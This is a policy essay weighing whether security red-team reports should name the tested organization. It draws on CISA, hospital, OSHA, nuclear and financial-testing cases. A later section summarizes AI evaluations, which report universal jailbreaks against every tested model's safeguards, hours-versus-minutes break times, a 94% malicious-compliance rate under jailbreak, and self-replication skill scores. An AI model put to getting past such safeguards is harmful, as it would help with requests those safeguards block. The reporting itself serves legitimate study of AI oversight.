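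CISA's advisories do have one advantage over NASA's reports, which is that a red team can describe failures the organization's staff missed. Nobody at Organization A noticed the intruders, so nobody there could have reported them. NASA's reports are also usually short accounts by one person, who may have misunderstood what happened.

Some of the same questions remain open for the aviation system. NASA warns that its reports are voluntary and cannot show how often a problem occurs. Flying has become much safer since the system began in 1976, but better aircraft, training and collision warnings also contributed. The evidence of benefit is clearer for particular hazards, where an analyst can trace a report to an alert and then to a corrected chart or procedure. CISA could trace the effects of its own advisories by asking software makers which defaults they changed and members of a body such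 as WaterISAC what they checked and repaired.

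## What is gained and lost by withholding the name

Defenders don't need the organization's name, but customers, investors and neighbors mostly want to know whether the attack worked on the organization they depend on.

### What a customer learns from an unnamed report

Suppose a CISA advisory describes a water utility whose network a red team took over, and 40 utilities fit the description. Before reading the advisory, a customer of one of the 40 thought such a team would have a 60% chance of taking over her utility's network. There is a 1 in 40 chance that the advisory is about her utility, in which case the team succeeded. Otherwise her estimate stays at 60%. Her new estimate is therefore 61% (1/40 × 100% + 39/40 × 60%), whereas it would be 100% if CISA had named her utility.

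She might raise her estimate a little further, because the advisory is also some evidence about utilities in general. But an investor choosing between two of the 40 would have to raise both estimates equally, so she would have no new reason to prefer either.

Results from many organizations can tell outsiders more. If CISA tested 40 utilities chosen at random from the whole country and broke into 38, a customer could estimate about a 95% chance that CISA could break into her own utility, without knowing which ones were tested. That might also be all a voter needs to decide whether to support stricter security rules. The customer can make this estimate only because nearly all the utilities had the same result. If CISA had broken into 20 of the 40, she could only guess about her own. CISA actually tests volunteers, so even a lopsided result would be weaker evidence about other utilities.

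Naming the organization does not give outsiders complete assurance either. Tang, Linden and colleagues point out in *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (2013) that insecurity is easy to prove, while nobody can prove security conclusively. A red team that breaks in shows that the organization was vulnerable at the time, but one that fails may have lacked time or skill. A named report is therefore better at warning outsiders than at reassuring them. The results of successful and failed tests also go out of date as networks change.

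### The candor argument

The main argument for withholding names is that organizations would otherwise stop asking for tests. It has four premises:

1. CISA can test organizations outside the federal government only if they ask.
2. Fewer of them would ask if CISA published their names.
3. With fewer requests, CISA would run fewer tests, and security would suffer.
4. No other arrangement would let CISA publish names and keep its volunteers.

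Tests are voluntary because Congress made them so, and Congress could change the law. CISA already tests federal agencies without their consent. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill that would allow compulsion in a related task, investigating break-ins by AI agents. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), it would create a board that could subpoena witnesses after attacks on federal systems or critical infrastructure. The board could also examine near misses. Because the board would not assign legal fault, companies would have less reason to hide their mistakes, although an honest account could still embarrass them.

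A subpoena can produce documents and testimony, but a red team also relies on the help of trusted agents inside the organization. Congress could compel a test but not guarantee candor, because an unwilling organization could warn its security staff, steer the team toward its best-protected systems, or have lawyers check every answer. A compelled test would still be worth having at an organization that would never volunteer, since a team can find out whether an outsider can get in without any inside help.

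Publishing names would plausibly deter volunteers. A manager who asks for a free test does not want it to lead to a lawsuit, a higher insurance premium or a bad headline. But no known study has measured how many organizations would withdraw. The retreat from publication in the electric-grid case is poor evidence of deterrence because those companies had not volunteered. Organizations that ask for tests today already accept a small risk that their names will leak, but that does not show they would accept certain publicity.

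Even if many volunteers withdrew, CISA might run as many tests as before. If 150 organizations applied for 50 places and half of them withdrew, CISA could still fill every place. The agency seems to be short of testers rather than volunteers. It keeps a waiting list, and it was far behind on its reviews of industrial networks even before around 1,000 workers left, according to Starks (2026), *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*.

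Which organizations withdraw matters more. Those that expect to do badly have the most to fear from publicity. If they leave the queue, CISA will use its 50 tests on organizations that need them less, and its published results will make everyone's security look better than it is. The candor argument is therefore more convincing about who gets tested than about how many tests are done.

The premise that no other arrangement would work is the weakest. CISA could promise to keep the name secret for a fixed period, say a year, and then publish it with an account of the repairs. The organization would have a deadline and a chance to show what it had fixed. The date could not depend on finishing the repairs, because an organization could then avoid publicity by never finishing them. Someone would also have to check the repairs, because a fix can fail, as the firewall in the November 2024 case did.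 But every repeat test takes testers away from another organization.

Another option is to name only the organizations that refuse to cooperate. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that investigated major security incidents for the US government, made a similar proposal in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It recommended that CISA check every year which protections the major cloud companies use, publish the results, and state when a company had refused to provide information. Under such a rule, a company would avoid bad publicity by cooperating.

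A policy of naming organizations that refuse to take part would be harder to apply to red-team tests. CISA would have to approach particular organizations instead of waiting for requests, and an organization might refuse for a good reason, such as having just paid for a private test. Naming those that refuse also helps readers identify the others. If CISA asks 12 utilities and names the three that refuse, anyone who knows which 12 it asked knows that it tested the other nine, and can narrow an unnamed advisory about one of them to those nine.

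Taken together, these points support withholding the name when CISA first publishes its findings. They do not support withholding it forever.

### Whether a name helps attackers

Another reason for secrecy, unrelated to volunteers, is that a name can direct attackers to a weak target. Tang and colleagues discuss research on a similar problem with software. When someone publishes a flaw, the maker tends to fix it faster, but attacks also become more frequent.

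Naming the organization would help some attackers more than others. Tang and colleagues explain that most victims are targets of opportunity, whom attackers find by looking for weaknesses they can exploit. These attackers can find an outdated web server by scanning the internet, whether or not CISA names its owner, but a scan will not reveal passwords on a shared drive or alerts that nobody reads. An attacker targeting one particular utility would gain the most from a named report, because it could serve as a plan of attack.

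Knowing that a red team succeeded is much less useful to an attacker than knowing how. After five published takeovers, a competent attacker would already expect most organizations to be vulnerable. CISA could therefore name the organization and publish a general result while withholding the technical details. However, if it published those details in a separate advisory without the name, readers might match the two.

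Some details stay useful to attackers longer than others. A stolen password is useless once someone changes it, but updating a server may take months. Dividing a network that was built without internal barriers, or merging several SOCs that cannot see one another's alerts, may take years, and a report that named the organization would help attackers until that work was finished. Naming it would carry some risk even after every listed weakness was fixed, because an organization with several serious weaknesses probably has others that the team did not find.

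The argument that naming the organization would help attackers is therefore strong in the first months after a test and much weaker once someone has confirmed the repairs. If an organization cannot fix some faults soon, CISA could publish a named report that leaves out the passages about them.

### When a report named the hospitals

The best-known comparison of public and private reports comes from hospitals. In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers that bought health care together, published ratings of 24 hospitals in south central Wisconsin, based on deaths and complications. The ratings went into the local newspaper and to many employees' homes. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared these hospitals with the state's other 98 general hospitals, each randomly assigned to receive either a private report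 on its own performance or no report. The researchers surveyed the hospitals' managers about nine months later, and *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) followed up on results over two years.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7** | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| **Improvement activities in cardiac care, out of 4** | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
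| **Low scorers in obstetrics working to reduce bleeding after birth** | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| **Low scorers in obstetrics still worse than expected two years later** | 1 of 8 | two-thirds of 15 | slightly under two-thirds of 12 |

The hospitals that got private reports knew as much about their own obstetric results as those in the public report, but they did much less about them. This comparison is the relevant one for red-team findings, because a tested organization already gets a private report. It suggests that some organizations act on bad results only when other people can see them.

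The evidence that public reporting increases effort is stronger than the evidence that it improves results. In a second analysis, which adjusted for hospital size, hospitals with public reports and hospitals with private reports both improved more than those with none, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other. A difference appeared only after the researchers left out one large hospital, the only one in the public group whose rating had fallen. Excluding a hospital because of its result is risky, and the public group had only eight low scorers, so a few hospitals could change the finding.

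The hospitals in the public group were also not chosen at random. They were all in the area where the Alliance bought care, and dealing with this large customer may already have made them more attentive to quality. But other studies support the finding about effort. The Hospitalist reports that nearly a dozen studies have fairly consistently found that public reporting prompts hospitals to work on quality.

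The hospitals seem to have acted to protect their reputations. The researchers examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift of patients from low-rated to high-rated hospitals. Local doctors mostly worked with a single hospital, so switching hospitals would usually have meant changing doctors too. But many residents remembered the ratings. Before the report, 40% of those surveyed could name a low-rated hospital. Shortly afterwards, 63% of those who had seen or heard about the report could do so, and two years later 46% could. Publishing names might therefore also motivate water utilities, whose customers usually cannot switch supplier either.

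Other features of the study do not apply to red-team reports. The Alliance rated all 24 hospitals on the same scale, using data the state already collected, so readers could quickly see which were best and worst. Hibbard and colleagues think this was probably necessary for the effect, along with wide distribution and the expectation of another report. A red team tests organizations one at a time, with different methods and usually without a scheduled return. Naming an organization with known weaknesses may also invite attacks, a risk that publishing a hospital's complication rate does not carry.

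Above all, the hospitals could not opt out. Managers of hospitals in the public report rated the validity of its data 2.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.6 among those with private reports, and the hospitals with the worst obstetric scores were the most negative. Hibbard and colleagues describe anger and distrust, and suggest that hospitals might react less badly if the first round of results were private. In a voluntary program, some of these hospitals would probably have left, and those with bad scores might well have left first. The study supports naming organizations, but it also supports the concern that the worst performers would stop volunteering.

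### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

A named report can also influence organizations that have not been tested. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules, began issuing a press release whenever a violation led to a fine of at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

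The cutoff made it possible to measure the effect of publicity. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming*, the economist Johnson (2020) used this difference to compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces. According to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*, the sample covered about 150,000 inspections.

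After an OSHA press release, other workplaces complied much better with the rules and had fewer injuries. JLC's *Study* reports a 73% improvement in compliance at nearby facilities, which OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve. Johnson found evidence that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association notes that press releases may work less well as unions and local newspapers decline.

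This finding gives reason to doubt that fewer tests would mean less security. Suppose one named report did as much good at other organizations as three unnamed ones. If CISA published named reports and lost half its tests as a result, it would still do more good at those organizations than before. The ratio is invented, but it shows that the number of tests is a poor measure of what they achieve.

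However, OSHA can inspect employers without being invited, so an employer that fears a press release has to fix its hazards. CISA tests only organizations that ask, and those that fear a report can choose not to. The same fear that made workplaces safer could therefore leave CISA with fewer volunteers and no improvement in security. Workers can also see a missing guardrail and complain about it, while few of a utility's customers or employees can tell that its network is badly protected. For these reasons, Johnson's result is better evidence for naming organizations after compulsory tests than after voluntary ones.

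### Publishing how much spam companies send

Andrew Whinston, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, and several colleagues have tested how publicity affects computer security. They measured the spam coming from organizations' networks. Most spam comes from computers that criminals have infected, so a network that sends a lot of it probably has poor security.

In the earlier experiment, Tang and colleagues, including Whinston, studied 1,718 networks in eight countries. Each month they published the names of the worst spammers in the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey, and promoted the rankings there. They withheld the figures for four similar countries. Spam fell by about 16% in the countries with published rankings, relative to the others. The researchers chose deliberately which countries' rankings to publish, so other events in those countries could explain part of the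 difference.

The later experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning organizations within one country. In *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?*, He, Lee and colleagues (2016) studied 7,919 US organizations. Brooks explains in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity* that the researchers sorted the organizations into groups of three, matched by industry and size. One organization in each group received nothing. Another received a private email with its spam volume, its rank among its peers and some of the internet addresses responsible. The third received a similar report and was told that anyone could look up its figures on a public website.

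Over the next six months, the private reports had no effect. Among the organizations with public reports, the 25% that had sent the most spam cut it by a third, while smaller spammers probably did not cut theirs. Organizations also responded to others in their industry, He and colleagues found.

Of the studies, this one is closest to the question of naming tested organizations, since it concerns security and assigned private and public reports at random. A private red-team report could still have an effect, because the client has asked for the test and learns exactly how someone got in. The organizations in the experiment had not asked for their spam figures, and an unexpected email about spam is easy to ignore. In Stock and colleagues' trial, private warnings also had more effect when they told people something new.

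Spam is also only a symptom, and a company can clean its infected computers without fixing the weakness that let the infection in. In an experiment with more than 1,200 Asian companies, researchers tested whether companies would improve their security if they knew more about it. The UBC Sauder School of Business reports that the companies were more likely to deal with spam from their own computers than with fraudulent websites on their servers, and that they gave security less priority when an attack was unlikely to harm them directly. This is a problem for assurance, which matters most when a break-in would harm outsiders.

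The researchers could name organizations without losing volunteers because they measured spam from outside and needed nobody's permission. According to Brooks, Whinston would like the government to fund a body that tracks several such measures and publicly reports the worst offenders. Such a body could work alongside red-team reports that don't name the organization. It would give customers some information about particular organizations, and organizations could still invite CISA to test them in confidence. But outside measurements would miss most of what a red team finds inside.

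### A report that named Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board brought together government officials and industry experts to investigate major incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021. Its April 2024 report covered a real intrusion from 2023, in which hackers linked to China got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The hackers had a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof that they were legitimate users. Microsoft had meant the key for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work for business and government accounts too.

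The board could have explained these technical failures without naming the company. It could also have disclosed that the company stopped replacing old keys in 2021, after replacing them manually led to a large outage, and that it had no alarm for keys that were too old. Other providers would have learned much the same lesson.

The board had to name Microsoft to address what the company had told the public, because nobody can correct a company's public statement without identifying the company. In September 2023 Microsoft said in a blog post that the hackers had most probably taken the key from a file saved during a system crash. It soon realized that it had no evidence the file contained the key, and it admitted this to the board in November. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. Until then, customers could believe that Microsoft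 knew how the theft had happened and had fixed the weakness.

Naming Microsoft also let the board make comparisons that customers could use. The board described protections at Google, Amazon and Oracle that Microsoft lacked, and concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. As further evidence, it cited a separate break-in that Microsoft had disclosed in January 2024. It recommended that the company's chief executive and directors publish a reform plan with specific deadlines that outsiders could check. Fortune (2024) called the report a scathing indictment.

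The Cyber Safety Review Board said Microsoft cooperated fully, giving long briefings and written answers. But when the board asked how the company was considering updating its blog post, Microsoft replied that the answer would disclose legally privileged information. Its cooperation shows that a company may be open with investigators who will name it, but the case was unusual because Microsoft sells to the government and had already announced the intrusion. It therefore had good reasons not to appear obstructive and no anonymity to protect. A small utility deciding whether to invite a red team has much more freedom to refuse.

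The board also protected many of its sources. Many of the report's footnotes contain only the word "Anonymized". Investigators can name the organization they are judging and still promise confidentiality to people who help them.

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. The report probably contributed to this, but Microsoft had already started a security program in November 2023, and the January break-in had brought further criticism.

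President Trump disbanded the board on January 21, 2025, before it was clear whether other companies would cooperate as readily. *Quo iisti CSRB?*, a critical blog post (Rosenzweig, 2026), does not connect the decision with the Microsoft report. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, another Chinese hacking campaign, but never published a review of it. By November 20, 2026, the United States had no similar body to replace the board.

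## How testers report on very small groups

The smaller the group, the more an unnamed failure counts against every member, including those that did well. In the earlier example, a report that could describe any of 40 utilities raised a customer's estimate of the risk to her own utility only from 60% to 61%. If the report could describe any of four utilities, her estimate would rise to 70% (1/4 × 100% + 3/4 × 60%). With two utilities, it would rise to 80%.

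Some testers publish findings about groups so small that readers can list most or all of the members. They usually protect the members by pooling results or leaving out numbers, but this works only if other public documents don't reveal the missing details.

### Themes from 13 financial tests

In Britain's CBEST program, private companies test major financial firms by attacking their live systems, imitating the foreign states, criminals and malicious insiders that could plausibly target them. The firms include banks, insurers, asset managers, and financial market infrastructures such as payment systems and clearing houses. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) use the results to supervise the firms.

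At first the regulators shared CBEST results only with participating firms, according to *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023), a note by the law firm Linklaters. They have since published themes from the results, and the FCA's *Cyber resilience good practice for firms* describes one of the annual reports as the first published in full.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments. It does not name any firms, give the number of firms in the program, or break down the tested firms by type, such as banks and insurers. The program is for firms whose failure could threaten the wider financial system, so anyone who follows British finance could name most of the candidates, though not the ones tested that year. A breakdown by type would expose some of the tested firms, because Britain has only a few clearing houses.

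Most of the weaknesses will be familiar to readers of CISA's reports. Testers exploited unpatched systems, readable passwords, accounts with too many rights, badly tuned alerts and networks without internal barriers. They also took advantage of help desks that did little or nothing to check who was asking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre adds in the same report that a real criminal group, Scattered Spider, has talked help desks into resetting passwords, which is information a defender at any company could act on.

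The Bank does not say how many firms had each weakness. It uses phrases such as "firms that did not maintain" a certain control, which would be true whether testers had found the problem once or 13 times. The report also has no figures on how often firms noticed the testers.

The only total in the Bank's report is 469 "successful tactics" across the 13 assessments, an average of 36 each. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalog the Bank used, has far fewer than 36 tactics, so the total must count individual techniques or repeated uses. Readers also can't tell from the total how the best and worst firms did, because it would be the same if testers had succeeded 39 times in each of 12 assessments and only once in the thirteenth.

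The Bank writes that CBEST provides "strong assurance". That may be true for the regulators, who know each firm's name and results and can press it to fix weaknesses. The firms' customers have to trust that the regulators do so. The Bank reports that firms exceeded their targets for using intelligence about attackers, but the firms graded themselves, and the Bank publishes neither the scores nor the targets.

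Since 2024 the regulators have also run a similar program, STAR-FS, for a wider range of financial firms. If enough firms took part, the regulators could publish how often each weakness appeared in that larger group, with less risk of identifying any one firm. The rates would describe a different mix of firms, but readers could tell common weaknesses from rare ones.

### Mock attacks on nuclear sites

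The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear sites, tests their guards with mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. These are physical attacks, not computer intrusions, but the NRC has to make similar decisions about what to publish. It inspects every power plant once every three years, normally with two exercises, and plants cannot opt out. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires a yearly report to Congress on the results (ENEWSPF, 2011).

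Inspectors tour the site, study its defenses and rehearse attacks on a mock-up. Members of the US Special Operations Command then help them write attack scenarios that probe possible weak points. A mock force carries out the attack with simulated weapons and explosives. At a power plant, it tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One group of guards tries to stop the mock force while another continues to protect the plant from real threats.

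The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 covers mock attacks at 17 power plants and one fuel facility. Of the 33 exercises held, 30 were effective, meaning the site carried out its protective strategy properly. Two were ineffective, and one was marginal because the attackers "destroyed" part of a set of vital equipment before the guards stopped them. Three more were cancelled because of bad weather and a government shutdown.

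The public report does not identify the plants with poor results. The NRC's website shows whether each plant's security findings were Green, the least serious of four grades, or more serious. But both ineffective exercises led to Green findings, and plants received 57 of those in 2025. Most of the year's findings came from cybersecurity inspections, so readers can't tell from a Green finding whether a plant's guards failed a mock attack.

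Congress gets more detail than the public does. The NRC (2026) states in its covering letter of June 2026 that the detailed results are in a nonpublic enclosure and that nothing in that year's reporting was classified. It also states that when inspectors find a problem, the NRC makes sure the site takes temporary measures, such as adding armed guards, until the site has fixed it. So even if a plant's neighbors don't know its result, they can know that a regulator has seen it and can act on it.

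The NRC plans to stop running its own exercises after 2028 and instead observe one exercise conducted by each site. Each inspection will then include one exercise instead of two, so the yearly totals will be smaller and each result will be easier to single out. The results will also be weaker evidence, because a company that plans its own test may avoid testing its site's weak points.

### Two fuel facilities with one owner

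The NRC's reports also cover Category I fuel facilities, which handle enough highly enriched uranium or similar material that they must guard against theft as well as sabotage. There are two, and the NRC names both: BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee. It listed the same two in its report for 2018.

The NRC withholds detailed information on security violations at these two sites, and it described this in the same words in its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024 and its report for 2025. But it publishes separate totals for their security inspections. In 2025 it carried out six inspections and found three violations, all concerning access control and all at the lowest of four severity levels.

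A reader who could not tell the sites apart would still know which company to hold responsible. BWXT's *Government Nuclear Operations* (2025) states that the company owns and operates the only two commercial facilities with an NRC license to process highly enriched uranium. Its web page on the Erwin plant describes Nuclear Fuel Services as a BWXT subsidiary. The pooled figures therefore describe one company, although statistical agencies usually require at least three contributors before they publish a business total.

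Readers can also tell the sites apart to some extent, because the NRC publishes its cover letters to them and withholds only the attached inspection reports. *Nuclear Fuel Services* (2025), an NRC letter about an inspection that ended in June 2025, reports one violation at the lowest level, which the company had found itself. The letter does not describe the violation, but all three violations in the yearly total concerned access control, so this one did too if the total includes it.

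Two other NRC letters report no violations of more than minor significance. *Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc* (2025) covers a May inspection in Erwin, and *BWXT Nuclear Operations Group, Inc* (2025) covers a December inspection in Lynchburg. The three letters do not explain two of the year's violations, so they do not show which site did worse.

The NRC took more care with the mock attacks, and combined the fuel facilities' results with those of the power plants. However, public documents make it possible to work out much of the fuel facilities' record:

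1. One fuel facility underwent a mock attack by the NRC in 2025. In the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Response to Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc* (2025), the agency discusses that site's 2025 exercise, so the site was almost certainly Erwin.
2. The NRC tests each site once in a three-year cycle, and it also tested one fuel facility in 2024, during the same cycle. If it kept to the schedule, that site was Lynchburg.
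3. The NRC states that every ineffective exercise since 2018 led to a Green finding. Fuel facilities don't receive color grades, so all eight ineffective exercises in those years must have taken place at power plants.

The table combines these deductions with the published totals.

| Category I fuel facilities | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Security inspections** | 10 | 6 |
| **Violations, all at the lowest level** | 2 | 3 |
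| **Subject of the violations** | Equipment performance, testing and maintenance | Access control |
| **Site of the NRC's mock attack** | Lynchburg, by elimination | Erwin, from the public letter |
| **Possible results of the exercises** | Effective, or indeterminate because something went wrong with the exercise | Effective or marginal, unless canceled |

Readers can narrow down the 2025 result further. Excluding the two ineffective exercises leaves 31, of which 30 were effective and one was marginal. If Erwin held both of its exercises and was no more likely than other sites to have had the marginal one, there is about a 94% chance (29/31) that both were effective.

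These deductions assume that the NRC worded its reports precisely, and the third could be wrong if the sentence about Green findings was careless. If they are right, they reveal mostly good news, which probably does little harm. But if a fuel facility had performed badly, the NRC could not truthfully have written that every ineffective exercise led to a Green finding. A reader who noticed the change could have identified the facility by looking up which site was due for a test that year.

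For serious violations, the NRC sometimes does the opposite of CISA and publishes the name but not the findings. In a public letter, *BWXT Nuclear Operations Group Lynchburg* (2022), the NRC announced that the site had broken security rules but withheld the description of what had happened. It decided against a fine after considering the company's repairs. The federal energy regulator's staff proposed much the same arrangement for electric utilities in 2019 and later dropped it.

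The letter gives neighbors of the Lynchburg site official confirmation of a security failure there, whereas CISA advisories do not identify the place where a failure occurred. It is of little use to security staff elsewhere, who cannot learn from it what went wrong. The NRC can name the site and still inspect it again, because the site needs a license to operate.

### Pooled results from AI models

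The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems since November 2023. It measures what the systems can do, for example in biology or hacking, and how hard it is to get past the safeguards that should stop them from helping with harmful requests. AISI tests the models and does not break into the developer's network, so its results don't show whether a thief could steal the model weights.

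AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together two years of this work. AISI says it aims to show broad trends rather than compare particular models or developers. The report mostly combines results or gives the best score so far. In one case, AISI reports that two unnamed models scored above 60% on tests of skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet.

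Pooling does not hide AISI's main result on safeguards. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model answer a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system whose safeguards they tested. So anyone who learns elsewhere that AISI tested a model's safeguards also knows that the testers got past them. The result may be out of date, because AISI helps developers fix the flaws it finds. It also may not apply to all of the more than 30 systems AISI tested, because AISI did not run every type of test on each one.

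Readers cannot tell how hard any particular company's model was to break. AISI compares two leading systems, Model A and Model B, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke Model A in 10 minutes using a publicly known flaw. Model B took more than seven hours and required a new method, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Both models count equally toward the finding that every system had a universal jailbreak, but a company choosing between them would want to know which one was harder to break.

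AISI does not name either model, but it gives some identifying details. Both were leading systems, released six months apart, and Model B had much stronger protection against biological misuse. Just before the comparison, AISI mentions OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods as examples of recent improvements. A reader might guess that Model B came from one of these companies but couldn't be sure, because AISI writes that several companies had added protections.

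The best place to look for confirmation would be the safety documents that developers publish with new models, some of which describe tests by outsiders. If one described an AISI attack that took just over seven hours, the model it covered would probably be Model B. Readers could then find candidates for Model A by checking which leading systems came out six months before or after Model B. Model B's developer has a good reason to publicize its result, and doing so could expose Model A's developer without that developer's consent.

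Customers can't work out the missing names from how capable the models are. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort a company puts into them. Customers can't see that effort from outside, which makes the names more important to them. A developer with weak safeguards is also under less pressure to improve them if nobody can identify it.

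AISI's choice not to name developers still has advantages. It tests safeguards in partnership with the leading developers, which might share less if AISI ranked them in public. AISI has not published evidence that naming developers would reduce their cooperation, so, as with CISA's volunteers, the size of this advantage is unknown. The report also shows governments that safeguards can improve a great deal in six months and that some developers have not kept up. Governments can use these findings to set rules for all developers without knowing which ones are behind.

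### Four named companies that could leave quietly

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to a wide range of nonpublic information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the nonpublic facts that METR could disclose.

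None of the companies could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments, but did not ask for approval. METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports to companies for review and approval. The companies could still limit what readers learned about them in other ways.

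| Term of the pilot | What readers cannot tell |
|---|---|
| A company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its nonpublic information | Whether other companies joined and then left |
| A company could redact its nonpublic facts or have METR present them without its name | Which company some of the facts describe |
| METR pointed out a redaction only if it judged the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions | How much supporting detail is missing |
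| METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment | What these claims were, and about whom |
| METR tried not to invite salient comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety | Which company did best or worst |

The most serious limit on what the report can show about the industry is that a company could leave without readers knowing. Suppose six companies had joined and the two with the most worrying results had left. METR would have published a report on the other four, which would have made the industry look safer than it was. There is no sign that this happened, but readers would see the same four names either way. They also can't hold a company's absence against it, because it may never have been invited.

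Leaving out a company's name also protects it less in a group of four. An outsider who reads a fact about "one participant" has four candidates, while staff at each of the other companies have three because they can rule out their own employer. If two of the remaining candidates have already published how they handle the matter, and the fact does not fit them, only one is left. To prevent this, a company might ask METR to remove the fact, and readers would lose the information as well as the name.

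METR is unusually open about these compromises. It writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the terms and what it chose to publish. It also states that, except where noted, no company removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment of what was important, but they at least know that. They learn much less from CISA's statement that it publishes "in coordination with" the tested organization.

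### Evaluations that name the developer

Governments sometimes name the developer when they publish test results. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and named the OpenAI and Anthropic models it compared them with. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A business can use this result when deciding whether to use DeepSeek, but AISI's comparison of the unnamed Models A and B doesn't help it choose a product.

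The center did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because the company publishes its model weights for anyone to download. Other researchers can also repeat the tests and challenge the results. A US agency has less to lose from criticizing a Chinese company than from criticizing an American one that gives it early access to new models. The American models also did better in this comparison, so their developers had little reason to object. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that the center would publish an equally unflattering result about an American developer.

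A joint test by AISI and the US center's predecessor provides better evidence. In November 2024 they published results from their pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They named both the model and the developer, even though publicly known jailbreaks had, in most cases, got past the built-in safeguards that the US testers tried.

Anthropic had given both institutes early access, so at least one developer has cooperated with testers who named it. But the result did little to distinguish Anthropic from other developers, because AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested. A company would have more reason not to cooperate if testers named it as the developer of a model that takes 10 minutes to break when another takes seven hours.

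## Whether a frontier AI developer can stay unnamed

The evaluations that named Anthropic and DeepSeek tested their models. A thief who wanted the model weights would attack the developer's network, staff or data centers, and no government appears to have published a red-team report on any of these. A government could leave the developer's name out of such a report, but only a handful of companies would fit the description.

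### What the government tests now

The US government has agreements with five companies to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, runs the tests. NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies provide their models and sometimes datasets and documentation, according to teiss' *What we know about US stress tests*. These sources do not show whether an intruder could copy the models' weights.

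The NSA has a separate program for models that are good at hacking. It measures them with a classified benchmark, and its director decides which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, under the nondisclosure terms in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that in August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all models, but he did not name the companies it was talking to or say whether any had given it access to an unreleased system.

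The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, comes closest to a test of how well developers protect their weights. It gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI technologies. The partnerships may include joint AI red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, and better physical and computer security at data centers. A joint exercise could involve attacking a developer's network or trying to make a model misbehave. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish the results. According to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the work falls to the NSA's AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026).

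Under a voluntary accord with President Trump, six companies have also promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. The auditors check that these controls work and report to a committee of the company's board. A company could pass such an audit even if an intruder could copy its model weights.

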